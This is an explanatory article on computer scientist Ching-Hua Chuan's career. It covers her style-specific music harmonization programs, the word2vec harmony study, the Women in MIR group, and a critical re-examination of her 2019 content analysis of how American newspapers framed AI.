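# Ching-Hua Chuan's career, from music computing to communication research on AI

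## Who is Ching-Hua Chuan, and how did a computer scientist come to a school of communication?

Ching-Hua Chuan is a computer scientist at the University of Miami School of Communication. She studies how people read about, talk to and judge artificial intelligence (AI). Before that, she worked on computers and music, and her doctoral project was a program that picks chords for a melody in the style of a particular rock band. Outside music, her best-known work is probably a 2019 study of how American newspapers covered AI, which she wrote with Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho. Her given name is printed as Ching-Hua on her papers, but the variant "Ching-Hung" also appears.

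Chuan started in music information retrieval, which uses computers to analyse, search and generate music. Its researchers come from engineering and computer science, as well as musicology and psychology. Her early papers, listed at Webis' *Ching-Hua Chuan*, show some of the field's range. In 2005 she and her doctoral supervisor, Elaine Chew, worked on finding the key of a piece from an audio recording, and in 2007 on locating the boundaries between musical phrases from the way a performer speeds up and slows down. A paper she wrote alone in 2011 dealt with retrieving songs by the style of their harmony. The accompaniment program is an example of music generation.

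The newspaper study uses content analysis, a standard method in communication research. Trained readers code each text by fixed categories, and the researchers count the codes. A coder might mark, for example, whether each article mentions a risk of AI. Like Chuan's music research, this method breaks something people normally take in whole, such as a song or a news story, into features that can be counted and compared. To check her program's results, Chuan could compare its chords with those the band had played. A content analysis has no such original, so it depends on different readers coding the same text in the same way.

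### From Taiwan to Los Angeles

Chuan earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University and then a PhD in computer science at the University of Southern California (USC), according to her University of Miami profile. She was a doctoral student in Chew's research group at USC from 2004 to 2008, according to the group's blog, MuCoaCo.

Chew is an engineer and an accomplished pianist, and her group treated musical performance as something to measure and model. That approach suited a student who wanted to build a musical partner out of software. Another of the group's projects was Mimi, a system by Alexandre François that learns from a musician during a performance and recombines the material into new improvisations.

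*Meet Ching-Hua Chuan* (Gynell, 2023), a profile for the University of Miami's data science institute, traces Chuan's dissertation to her years as a guitarist in Taiwanese bands. At USC, far from her bandmates, she wondered whether she could train a computer to learn how a specific musician played and then write new music in the same way. "I built that system for myself," she recalled. It impressed her advisers enough to become her dissertation topic. An earlier Live Science article, *You Write the Melody, Computer Handles Harmony*, published during her first job after the PhD, supports this account. It describes her as a former rock guitarist who had trained the program on albums by her favorite musicians.

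### Three universities in Florida

Her first post was as an assistant professor of computer science at Barry University in Miami Shores, from 2008 to 2010. She kept working with Chew. Chuan was publications chair of the second international conference on mathematics and computation in music, which Yale University hosted in June 2009, and she edited the proceedings with Chew and Adrian Childs of the University of Georgia.

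In 2010 she moved to the School of Computing at the University of North Florida, in Jacksonville, where she stayed for at least six and a half years. The exact month she started is uncertain, but on September 30 of that year MuCoaCo said she had started recently. In September 2014 she gave a short radio talk, "Composing with Computers", on *The Academic Minute*, which features a different professor each day. WAMC in New York and more than 60 other stations broadcast the talk. Inside Higher Ed also carried it and introduced her as an assistant professor of computing.

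*Modeling Musical Context Using Word2vec* (Herremans and Chuan, 2017) still listed a North Florida address for Chuan in June 2017. By June 2018 she had moved to the University of Miami's School of Communication, though the exact date is unknown.

A computer scientist fits in at the School of Communication better than its name suggests. Its Department of Interactive Media, which Kim Grinfeder founded in 2020, teaches immersive media and the design of experiences and information, according to his University of Miami profile. Students of these subjects need teachers who can build software as well as teachers who can study its users. Gynell says Chuan became an assistant professor in the department in 2021. Before that, she seems to have been an associate professor in the school's older Department of Cinema and Interactive Media; her University of Miami research profile still lists both departments.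 This would explain why the higher title sometimes appears next to her name.

Her present title is the lower one, Assistant Professor of Interactive Media. The university's profile listed it in July 2026, and there is no clear sign of a later change. *Promotion and Tenure Awards Effective June 1, 2025* (Prado, 2025) lists only Barbara Millet from her department. Since the fall of 2023, Chuan has also held a joint appointment at the university's Frost Institute for Data Science and Computing. Grinfeder directs the institute's work on human-centered computing, which is the design and study of computer systems starting from the people who use them.

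In the 2023 interview, Chuan described her aim but did not explain why she changed fields. She saw a "huge gap" between people who know the technology and the general population, and said, "I want to close that gap." She wanted to explain technical matters in terms people understand, so that they would use AI instead of fearing it. Gynell presents her whole career as continuous, with the music program as the start of her human-centered work. Chuan's remarks give this some support. She said she analyzes music "from a human's perspective" and pointed out that people with no musical training can still hear that a song sounds happy.

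The profile welcomed her to a new appointment, and such pieces tend to make careers look planned. The dates show that she took up new subjects while still working on music. In 2018 she published on music and, in December, presented work on using neural networks to sort the eligibility rules of clinical trials. This was a computer scientist's task that fed into a chatbot for patients, and it used much the same machine learning skills as her music research. The newspaper study followed in 2019.

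### Women in Music Information Retrieval

Chuan's most lasting contribution to her first field may be Women in Music Information Retrieval (WiMIR), which started in 2011. The University of Miami names her as its founder. Men dominated the field at the time, and the group aimed to promote women's role in it and widen their opportunities.

This took place at the annual conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), in Miami that October. Chuan also had a paper on the program. *A Comparison of Statistical and Rule-Based Models for Style-Specific Harmonization* (Chuan, 2011) tested three ways of choosing chords in an artist's style. Sources differ slightly on when the meetings began. ISMIR's general account of the group places the first one at the Miami conference, while its *Women in MIR (WiMIR) Session*, from the 2017 conference, counts annual meetings from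 2012. This is probably because the earliest meetings were informal and took place outside the conference program.

WiMIR's meeting has been a plenary session of the main conference since 2015. Its mentoring program, which began in 2016, pairs women in the field with more senior women or male allies. Each pair holds four remote sessions between January and June, on topics ranging from technical research and career development to work-life balance and dealing with sexism. Companies including Spotify and the music-app maker Smule have given money. The group also keeps a directory of women in the field for anyone looking for keynote speakers, reviewers or committee members.

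In 2018 WiMIR added a workshop, where participants try out early research ideas under an experienced leader. The first took place in Paris on September 28, the day after that year's conference ended. Chew was one of the leaders. Her project, as announced on a King's College London site, applied methods for analyzing musical rhythm to recordings of irregular heartbeats. The workshop went online in 2020 because of the pandemic.

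### Awards and work in augmented reality

The awards her university lists also move from computing to communication. In 2010 Chuan won the prize for the best paper by a new investigator at a large conference, the Grace Hopper Celebration of Women in Computing. The winning paper, "Hybrid Methods for Generating and Evaluating Style-Specific Accompaniment", came out of her work on the accompaniment program.

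Both of the later awards date from 2022 and are in advertising and public relations. One was a best paper award from the *Journal of Current Issues and Research in Advertising*, though the university doesn't name the winning article. The other made her an Arthur Page Legacy Scholar for her work on a team that developed a mobile app to encourage environmentally friendly habits. *Ching-Hua Chuan*, her biography for the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH Asia, describes the app as "theory-based", meaning that its design started from existing theory.

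Her university profile also features a project for NASA SUITS (Spacesuit User Interface Technologies for Students), an augmented reality design challenge that NASA launched in 2017. Augmented reality overlays computer-generated information on a person's view of the real world. In *USC Students Compete in Augmented Reality NASA SUITS Challenge*, Shah (2022) explains that students design displays that show astronauts in spacesuits information such as vital signs and location. NASA selected ten teams in the round Shah describes, which was about interfaces for exploring the Moon and Mars.

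Chuan has also used related technology for job training. Gynell describes a system that shows new car factory workers what to do, instead of having them read the steps in a manual. Earlier systems shut down when a trainee made a mistake or skipped a step. Chuan added AI that corrects the error or reminds the trainee of the missing step, so the system works more like a teacher. She has also worked on interactive games for learning American Sign Language. In projects like these she builds the technology herself, unlike colleagues who study only how people respond to technology that others have made.

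### The people she works with

Chuan has done nearly all of her research with others. In music, her main collaborator was Chew, with whom she worked on key finding, phrasing and accompaniment. She also worked with Dorien Herremans, a music computing researcher who was at Queen Mary University of London in 2017, on applying word2vec, a language-processing technique, to Beethoven's piano sonatas. Also in 2017, Herremans, Chuan and Chew published a survey of systems that generate music. Kat Agres, who studies music cognition, joined Chuan and Herremans for *From Context to Concept* (2018), a follow-up to the word2vec work. In communication, Chuan's main collaborator is Tsai, who has a PhD in advertising from the University of Texas at Austin. According to the University of Miami, Tsai first studied subjects such as minority consumers' responses to advertising, and later chatbots and augmented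 reality. More recently she has turned to responsible AI and AI literacy (SIGGRAPH Asia, *Wan-Hsiu Tsai*). *Promotion and Tenure Awards Effective June 1, 2021* (Duerk, 2021) lists her promotion to full professor. She now chairs the Department of Strategic Communication, which is in the same school as Chuan's department. Cho, their co-author on the newspaper study, is not on the faculty list in the University of Miami's *Department of Strategic Communication* (2026), and her current post is uncertain. Chuan has also studied how people respond to AI with three other communication researchers: Shiyun Tian, Michel Dupagne and Ruoyu Sun, who is also at the School of Communication, according to Seelig, Sun and colleagues.

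## How did her programs learn musical style and harmony?

Chuan's accompaniment program is called Automatic Style-Specific Accompaniment (ASSA). The user supplies a melody and a few songs by one artist, with their chords, and the program returns a sequence of chords for the melody. ASSA handles only this task, known as harmonization, and leaves rhythm and instruments to the user. Chuan explains in *Supporting Compositional Creativity Using Automatic Style-Specific Accompaniment* that many people without musical training sing karaoke well but have trouble finding chords for the tunes they sing. With ASSA, they can choose a style by choosing songs.

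### From a few songs to a chord sequence

A C major chord consists of the notes C, E and G. While that chord sounds, an E in the melody is a chord tone and a D is a non-chord tone. Artists differ in which notes they leave outside the chord, so ASSA first learns to tell the two kinds apart. It describes every melody note in the example songs by 73 attributes, such as its pitch, its length, the strength of the beat it falls on and how the melody arrives at it and leaves it. From these it builds a decision tree, a series of simple questions that sorts chord tones from other notes. *A System for Automatic Audio Harmonization* (Yogev and Lerch, 2008) mentions a support vector machine instead, so the method probably changed between versions.

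The program then applies the tree to the new melody and looks for bars where the chord is fairly obvious. A bar counts as obvious if its chord tones include the third, which is the middle note of a three-note chord, or triad. These bars serve as checkpoints that divide the melody into short stretches, and ASSA harmonizes each stretch separately.

ASSA fills the stretches using neo-Riemannian transforms, which music theorists use to describe how one triad turns into another. The leading-tone exchange, or L, turns C major (C, E, G) into E minor (E, G, B) by moving the C down to B. The same operation turns F major into A minor. A program that counts pairs of chords treats these as two unrelated events, but ASSA counts both as L. This lets it get more out of a small number of example songs. If a band goes from G major to C major in one of them, ASSA can suggest going from C major to F major,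 which is the same move starting on a different chord.

ASSA scores each possible chord sequence with a Markov chain, a model in which each step depends only on the one before:

P(sequence) = P(C₁ | S₁) × P(N₁,₂ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Nₙ₋₁,ₙ | Sₙ₋₁, Sₙ)

Here C₁ is the first chord, each N is the transform between two neighboring chords, and each S is a position in the phrase (start, middle, ending or final). The probabilities come from the example songs. Suppose the first chord has a probability of 0.5 and the next two transforms have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. The sequence then scores 0.04, and the program compares that score with those of all the other candidates. Finally, the program joins the stretches and refines the result.

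Music theory thus supplies the chord tones, phrase positions and transforms that ASSA uses, and the songs determine which of these it favors. Cao (2009), in *Automatic Accompaniment of Vocal Melodies in the Context of Popular Music*, pointed out that having to enter the melody as a score or a MIDI file, which stores notes instead of sound, could put off amateurs who might enjoy such a program. Chuan did make the output easier to edit, with a visual editor that let people change the finished chords by coloring cells and dragging dots, without any musical labels.

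### How close did it get to the band?

Researchers had mostly judged such programs by asking people for their opinion. ASSA's own first evaluation was an informal Turing test, in which participants heard a song with the original chords and with the generated ones and had to say who had made each version. Chuan and Chew (2008), in *Evaluating and Visualizing Effectiveness of Style Emulation in Musical Accompaniment*, proposed six measures that compare the generated chords with the band's own:

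- the share of melody notes that the program sorts correctly into chord tones and non-chord tones
- the share of chords identical to the band's
- the share of chords closely related to the band's, including identical ones
- the average number of neo-Riemannian steps between the generated chord and the original, from 0 to 7
- the difference between the two versions in the intervals between melody and chords
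- the same difference, with extra weight on intervals that are rare in the original, because a rare dissonance can strongly affect the perceived style

They used five albums by Green Day, Keane and Radiohead and took the original chords from commercial lead sheets, which print a melody with chord names. On average, Chuan reports, 25% of ASSA's chords were identical to the band's and 77% were closely related. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because many chords count as closely related. For a C major chord, they are C, G and F major and the minor chords on C, D, E, F, G and A. These are nine of the 24 major and minor triads, so blind guessing would score about 38%. But guessing would find the identical chord only about 4% of the time, so ASSA had clearly learned something.

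Oddly, the program did better when it was trained on fewer songs. Chuan and Chew compared training it on all the other songs from an album with training it on just one of them. Even the song that left the program worst at sorting chord tones gave better results than the full set on the five other measures. Training on three songs chosen because they shared many chords with the test song gave still better results on most measures. But songs can't be chosen this way for a new melody, because it has no chords yet to compare.

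ASSA was also compared with the Harmonic Analyzer, a program by David Temperley and Daniel Sleator that works entirely by rules from Western classical music. ASSA, which was trained on Radiohead, found more of the exact chords, but the Harmonic Analyzer, which had no information about the band, had a higher share of closely related ones.

### Rules, statistics or both?

Chuan returned to this comparison in 2011 with 140 songs by seven bands: the Beatles, Bon Jovi, Green Day, Guns N' Roses, Indigo Girls, Keane and Radiohead. She gave the programs the key of each song and the points where the chords change, so they only had to pick the chords.

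The Harmonic Analyzer was rule-based, and ASSA was a hybrid of rules and statistics. The Harmonic Analyzer's rules favor chords that fit the melody notes, change on strong beats and stay close to recent chords. They allow a clashing note if it is weak and soon moves by a step. The statistical model was a hidden Markov model adapted from MySong, a program that harmonizes singing. It learns only how often each pitch occurs with each chord and how often one chord follows another.

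Chuan held out one song at a time and trained the two learning programs on other songs by the same band. She varied the number of training songs and, for each test song and number, used up to 120 randomly chosen training sets.

| Measure | Rule-based | Statistical | Hybrid (ASSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical chords | Too variable to rank | Falls with more songs, for all bands but one | Rises with more songs; generally at least equals the statistical model |
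| Closely related chords | Best overall | Falls with more songs | Rises with more songs |
| Different chords per song | Closest to the band, slightly too few | Rises with more songs | Falls toward the band's number |
| Chords absent from the training songs | Needs no training songs | None | Too many with few songs, steadier with more |

No model was clearly best overall. The hybrid produced more exact matches and could generate chords that weren't in its training examples, which a band's next song may well need. But with few examples, it generated too many of these new chords.

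This time more songs helped ASSA, the reverse of the 2008 result. Chuan did not explain the change, but it may be due to the studies' different designs. The earlier study compared selected single songs with nearly a whole album, while the later one averaged over random sets. The claim that one song is enough therefore needs some caution.

Both studies are also limited because a chord that differs from the record isn't necessarily wrong or out of style. A band could have harmonized its own tune in several good ways.

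### Learning harmony from neighboring slices

ASSA relied on concepts that people had defined in advance, such as chord tone and phrase position. *From Context to Concept*, Chuan's 2018 study with Agres and Herremans, tested how much harmony a program can learn without being given such concepts. Word2vec gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near words used in similar contexts. The study applied it to slices of music instead of words.

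They cut each piece into slices one beat long and recorded the pitch classes in each. A pitch class is a note regardless of octave, so every C counts as the same C. Chopin's Mazurka Op. 67 No. 4 begins with an E, which gives the slice {E}. On the next beat an A enters while the E still sounds, so the second slice is {E, A}. Nobody labeled chords or keys. The model treats each slice as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in its input shows that {E} and {E, A} share a note.

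The skip-gram version of word2vec learns to predict the slices around a given slice, here with a window size of four. Training mixes real neighbors with random slices and adjusts the embeddings to make the real ones more probable. If two slices tend to have the same neighbors, the same predictions suit both, so their embeddings become more similar.

The team started from a collection of about 130,000 MIDI files and kept the 23,178 pieces with a genre label, from eight genres including classical, folk and metal. These contained 4,076 different slices, nearly all of the 4,096 combinations that twelve pitch classes allow, counting silence. The model learned 256-dimensional embeddings for the 500 most frequent slices and replaced all the others with a dummy symbol.

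The study measured closeness by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their length:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Multiplying the matching numbers in A and B and adding the results gives A · B. |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, with two dimensions instead of 256, if A = (1, 2) and B = (2, 1), then A · B = 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and both lengths are √5, so the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The distance is 0 for (1, 2) and (2, 4), which point the same way, and 1 for (1, 2) and (2, −1), which are at right angles.

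The team measured the distance from a key's home chord to six other triads. In the key of C major, the chords G major, F major and A minor are closely related to the home chord, while E-flat major, D-flat major and G minor are more remote. The closely related chords generally had smaller distances, and the same held in the keys of G major and F major. Shared notes can't explain this, because the model had no access to the notes inside a slice. The result is good evidence that context alone carries some information about harmony, though it covers only a few triads in three keys.

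The circle of fifths arranges the twelve keys so that neighbors share all but one of their notes. To see whether the embeddings reflect this, the team transposed each of the 24 preludes in Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* into the other eleven keys and averaged the embeddings of the slices in each version. The averages were close together for neighboring keys and far apart for remote ones. This is weaker evidence than the chord result, because a piece in C major and its copy in G major contain many of the same slices, so their averages would be fairly close even if the embeddings were random.

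A related test has a similar problem. Word2vec is famous for analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", where the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". A musical equivalent would be "C major is to G major as G major is to D major". Parallel steps would have an angle of zero between them, but for keys a fifth apart the angles were between 108.8 and 121.3 degrees. The study presents this regularity as a trace of the circle of fifths. However, the two steps share a chord, here G major, and for any three points at equal distances from each other, the angle between two such steps is exactly 120 degrees. Steps from a major chord to its relative minor don't share a chord from one key to the next, and the study found no pattern in them.

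The last experiment used the embeddings to rewrite music. For each slice it replaces, the program collects the closest 1, 5, 10 or 20 slices and counts how often each pitch class appears in them. It then picks the candidate that best fits those counts, if possible one with the same number of pitch classes as the original. The team tried this on the first 30 beats of the Chopin mazurka and examined three of them closely. The nearest slice did not always fit the key. With larger groups, fewer notes fell outside the key, and with 20 slices none did, but the replacements were further from the originals. Chuan and her co-authors offered this as an illustration and did not assess the quality of the music.

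A short distance means that two slices occur in similar surroundings. None of these tests involved listeners, so they don't show whether people hear such slices as related.

The word2vec model still depended on some human choices, such as using beat-long slices and ignoring octaves, but it needed far less music theory than ASSA. It also needed far more data: thousands of pieces, where ASSA could work with a handful of songs. Because it mixed eight genres into a single space, it cannot represent how Keane's style differs from Green Day's.

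### Style-specific accompaniment in 2026

AI systems such as Suno and Udio can now produce complete songs as audio, but they give users little direct control over the notes. Partly for that reason, research on accompaniment in a chosen style continues, and some of it resembles ASSA. In 2026, *Style-Specific Accompaniment Generation via Constrained Discrete Optimization*, by Lew, Leow and Agres, presented FlexFlow, which needs no training and can work from a single phrase of accompaniment. Agres also worked on the word2vec study.

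FlexFlow handles the step after ASSA. The user supplies the melody, its chords and the reference phrase, and the program writes the notes that an accompanist would play. It cuts the phrase into short fragments and shifts each one so that its lowest note matches the bass of the current chord. It then moves any note outside the chord to the nearest chord note, while keeping the line rising and falling as it did in the reference. Style here means the shape of that line. The program also adds a held note at the end of each phrase marked for closure.

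The team compared FlexFlow with two neural systems, AccoMontage and Whole Song Generation, by asking 40 musically trained people to choose the more harmonious accompaniment in each pair they heard. FlexFlow won 68.3% of the votes against Whole Song Generation. Against AccoMontage it won 56.9%, or 70 of 123 votes, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Human-written accompaniments did no better against AccoMontage, winning 49.2%. Participants judged harmony, so the votes don't show whether anyone recognized the style.

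In *Style-Specific Harmonization by Multi-Objective Optimization without Training*, Lew, Leow and Agres describe FlexChord, the same team's method for choosing the chords themselves. It counts how often one chord follows another in the reference music, which can be a single piece. For most chords, it shortlists the most likely successors, five in the team's tests, and keeps the one that clashes least with the melody. They list the method in Chuan and Chew's 2011 journal article, *Generating and Evaluating Musical Harmonizations That Emulate Style*, among earlier ones that used a small set of examples to estimate how likely one chord is to follow another.

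In *Structure-Aware Piano Accompaniment via Style Planning and Dataset-Aligned Pattern Retrieval*, Zang, Yu and Yu (2026) train a neural network to plan six features of each bar, such as loudness, rhythmic activity and register, rather than generate notes. A search program then finds a bar with those features among recordings of pianists playing 909 Chinese pop songs, and adapts its notes to the new chords. Users can steer the plan with 15 keywords, such as "gentle" or "busy", so style here means a manner of playing rather than a band's habits.

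Zang and colleagues chose this design because 909 songs is a small collection for training a neural network. In their early trials, models that generated notes directly from it tended to produce repetitive music and lose the structure of the song. Their remedy, which resembles Chuan and Chew's, is to label each chord by its role in the key instead of its name, so that a pattern from one song can be used in another.

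## What did the 2019 study of AI in American newspapers find, and how well do its numbers hold up?

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined which subjects the American press connected with AI and from what perspective it presented them. Three graduate students read articles and sorted them by hand, whereas programs had sorted the notes and chords in Chuan's music research.

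Little research on news coverage of AI existed at the time. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had studied 30 years of the New York Times and found mostly optimistic coverage, with growing concern in recent years. Chuan and colleagues objected that their study covered only one newspaper and did not use a theory of news coverage.

### Topic and frame

They chose framing theory. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them stand out in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. If a bank bought an AI system and laid off 200 clerks, one newspaper might present the layoffs as an unavoidable result of progress and another as a failure of regulation. Both could get every fact right and still leave readers with different ideas of what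 went wrong and who should act.

The study separates frames from topics. A topic is what an article is about, and a frame is the perspective from which it presents that subject. The team looked at two pairs of frames, which they took from earlier research on news about medical nanotechnology:

- A *personal* frame concentrates on individuals and their experiences or opinions, while a *societal* frame deals with general consequences, policy or public opinion.
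- An *episodic* frame presents a single case or event, such as a press conference for a new product, while a *thematic* frame puts AI in a wider context, such as its effect on various industries.

Each pair also had a middle category for articles that mixed the two. In the bank example, the topic is business. A profile of one dismissed clerk would be personal and episodic, and an article on how automation is affecting office work nationwide would be societal and thematic.

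These frames are narrower than Entman's definition. The team also recorded risks, benefits and overall tone, which come close to the moral judgment in his definition, but not whom an article blames or what remedy it favors. The two articles about the bank could therefore receive the same frame codes.

### How the team chose and read the articles

The team searched two news databases for articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post, USA Today, the Los Angeles Times and the New York Post that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" and were published between January 2009 and September 16, 2018. They then drew a stratified sample of 399 articles, grouping the articles by newspaper and year and picking at random from each group in proportion to its size. Coverage grew so fast that 332 of the 399 articles date from 2016 or later, according to the paper's yearly figures.

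For each article, the coders recorded the main topic, any other topics, the frames, the tone and the kinds of people cited. They had a list of eight types of risk: job losses, bias, loss of privacy, misuse, AI running out of control, unforeseeable dangers, ethical concerns and the technology's shortcomings. The list of benefits had only three: economic gains, better lives, and less human bias or inequality. They also rated on a three-point scale how specifically an article discussed each risk or benefit.

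An article could qualify for the study with only a passing mention of the search phrase. That probably helps explain why 115 of the 399 articles mentioned neither a risk nor a benefit.

### What they found

Business was the main topic of 143 articles, well ahead of science and technology, and it came up in 264, or 66.2% of all the articles studied. Reporters cited someone connected with a company in 64.7% of the articles, scientists in 29.1%, and experts outside science in 23.6%. They seldom cited politicians and officials, though they did so more often from 2015.

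The coders found at least one benefit in 52.9% of the articles and at least one risk in 47.6%. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and loss of privacy. Journalists were generally more specific about risks than benefits. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and shortcomings all had higher average specificity ratings than any benefit. Journalists were much vaguer about threats to human existence and AI running out of control.

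Nearly half of the articles (48.1%) had a societal frame and about a quarter had a personal one. Episodic frames were more common than thematic ones (61.2% to 26.8%). Business articles tended to be personal and episodic, while articles about threats or politics tended to be societal and thematic.

The mix of risks and benefits also depended on the topic:

| Main topic | Risks only | Benefits only | Both | Neither | Total |
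|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 15 | 51 | 31 | 46 | 143 |
| Science and technology | 23 | 24 | 29 | 20 | 96 |
| Politics and policy | 16 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 49 |
| Threats | 13 | 0 | 17 | 4 | 34 |
| Ethics | 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 25 |
| Science fiction | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Education | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Entertainment | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| **All articles** | **89** | **96** | **99** | **115** | **399** |

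If topic made no difference, about 32 of the business articles would mention only risks (143 × 89 / 399) and about 34 would mention only benefits. The actual counts were 15 and 51.

Ethics was the main topic of only 25 articles, but it came up more often as a side topic, rising from 8.1% of all articles in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018. Chuan and colleagues found that most of the articles mainly about ethics raised general questions about issues such as privacy or misuse, often only in the title, the introduction or the closing paragraph. This seems slightly at odds with the high specificity ratings for those same risks, though perhaps the ratings were high only compared with those for the benefits. The team called for more concrete discussion of both risks and benefits, so that readers could judge the uses of AI critically.

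They also tried to fit AI coverage into a model from research on news about AIDS in the 1980s, in which coverage of a new issue moves through initial, scientific, human and political stages. They read the many episodic articles and the attention to science as signs of an early stage, and the societal frames and growing interest in policy as signs of a move to the later ones. The fit is loose because the model has no stage for business, the leading topic in most years.

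Chuan and colleagues say they do not assume that this coverage changed public opinion. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they justify their call for deeper coverage by saying that news media influence people's attitudes. That may well be true, but their content analysis cannot test it, because the only readers it involved were the coders.

### Do the numbers add up?

The calculations that follow are new. They use the study's published figures but do not appear in the paper.

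The paper's total of 2,485 articles does not match its counts for the five newspapers, which add up to 2,211: 1,475 for the New York Times, 293 for USA Today, 274 for the Los Angeles Times, 155 for the Washington Post and 14 for the New York Post. The difference is 274, exactly the count for the Los Angeles Times, so someone probably added that newspaper twice. This mistake would matter only if it also affected the sampling, because the sample would then include too many Los Angeles Times articles.

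A second discrepancy affects one of the main findings, that newspapers discussed benefits more often than risks. The text reports that 211 articles mentioned a benefit and 190 a risk, but the table shows 195 (96 + 99) and 188 (89 + 99). With the table's figures, the gap shrinks from 5.3 percentage points to 1.8.

Is a lead that small meaningful? McNemar's test, which suits paired yes-or-no codes like these, sets aside the articles that mention both or neither, since they favor neither side. It then compares the rest:

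(96 − 89)² / (96 + 89) = 49 / 185 ≈ 0.26

The result is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so the test doesn't show a difference between the two. If the totals in the text are right instead, and 115 articles mentioned neither, then 94 articles mentioned only benefits and 73 only risks. That gives a result of about 2.6, which is still below the threshold.

The small lead for benefits also comes entirely from business coverage. Without the business articles, articles that mention only risks outnumber those that mention only benefits by 74 to 45, and the test statistic is 7.1. But some of that gap is built into the categories, because an article about threats will nearly always mention a risk. With those articles also excluded, the count is 61 to 45 and the test statistic is 2.4. The safest reading is that business articles leaned toward benefits and the rest of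 the coverage leaned toward risks, perhaps only slightly.

Chuan and colleagues also based their finding on the total number of times each type of risk and benefit was mentioned. Benefits such as economic gains came up much more often than risks did. However, the researchers had divided the risks into many narrow types and the benefits into three broad ones, so any one type of benefit would tend to get more mentions than any one type of risk, even if journalists wrote about both equally often.

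Other results hold up better. The table's rows and columns add up correctly. The team reported a chi-square statistic of 87 for the link between topic and the mix of risks and benefits, and I get about 88 when I recompute it from the table. This statistic measures how far the counts differ from what they would be if topic made no difference. It can be unreliable when categories are small, as several are here, but the five largest topics alone contribute about 64 of the total. The rise in coverage of ethics is also much too large to be an accident of sampling. The percentages correspond to about 10 of 123 articles in 2017 and 38 of 142 in 2018.

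### How reliable was the coding?

The three students all coded the same 40 articles so that the team could compare their answers. The average reliability was 0.8, by a formula that William Perreault and Laurence Leigh published in 1989:

reliability = √[(A − 1/k) × k / (k − 1)]

Here A is the share of cases in which two coders agree, and k is the number of categories they choose from. For a yes-or-no code, k is 2, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to 82% agreement.

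That is respectable for a code that applies to about half of the articles, such as whether an article mentions a risk, but it may mean nothing for a rare code. If two coders each marked 10% of the articles at random as mentioning ethics, they would both mark the same 1% and both leave the same 81% unmarked. They would agree on 82% of the articles, which gives a score of 0.8.

The paper gives only the average agreement, not separate figures for topics, frames or risks. An average of 0.8 could combine excellent agreement on sources with poor agreement on ethics or specificity, which require more judgment. The table shows that the coders recorded neither a risk nor a benefit in four of the 34 articles whose main topic was threats. Those threats may not have fit any type on their list, or the coders may have been inconsistent.

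The sharp rise in coverage of ethics in 2018 is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Poor reliability alone would not explain it, because random mistakes would affect both years in much the same way.

Another limit is that the New York Times published 67% of the articles, by the corrected count. In a proportional sample, about 266 of the 399 articles would come from the New York Times and two or three from the New York Post. Proportional sampling is a reasonable way to represent the articles that appeared, but it means that a study meant to look beyond the New York Times is still mostly about that paper. The team did not report results for each newspaper separately.

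### What have later studies found?

Chuan returned to the subject as sole author of "A critical review of news framing of artificial intelligence", a chapter in Lindgren's *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The next chapter, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, surveys research on AI in the media. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, Brause's team reviewed 30 studies and found that most reported a strong increase in coverage, largely positive evaluations and an economic framing. The 2019 study's findings on the volume of coverage and economic framing fit this pattern, but its evidence for positive evaluations is weaker.

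The closest comparison is *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which analyzed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Three graduate students again did the coding. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for how common each code is and so avoids the problem with rare ones. The scores were generally above 0.80.

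Benefits predominated in 46% of these articles and costs, which included risks and technical limits, in 37%. The overall lead for benefits, which resembles the 2019 result, comes from the Wall Street Journal, where benefits led by 58 articles to 27. In the other two newspapers combined, costs led by 50 to 37, going by the published percentages. The 2019 sample did not include the Wall Street Journal, and adding it would probably have made the coverage look more favorable. An overall balance of risks and benefits therefore depends as much on the choice of newspapers as on press coverage in general.

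The later articles were also more likely to discuss both sides. In the 2019 study, 35% of the articles that mentioned any risk or benefit mentioned both. At least 49% of the later articles discussed both drawbacks and benefits. Journalists may have become more balanced, but the samples also differ. Vicsek and colleagues kept only articles with AI as a central topic, which have more room to discuss both.

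The technology's shortcomings were the most commonly mentioned drawback, appearing in 53% of the articles. They had also been one of the leading risks in 2019, as had job losses, but only five of these 208 articles mentioned fears of massive job losses.

Vicsek and colleagues also examined sources more closely. The 2019 team counted how often journalists cited business people but did not examine whether those articles were more favorable. In the later study, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone linked to a company. Vicsek's team also checked whether the people cited had a stake in the particular AI product under discussion, as its developers or sellers do. When journalists cited only such people, benefits predominated in 71% of the articles, compared with 12% when they cited only others or nobody. This does not prove that the sources caused the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch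 is likely both to call the maker and to describe what the product does well. In the New York Times, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasized costs, usually because the journalists added their own criticism, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

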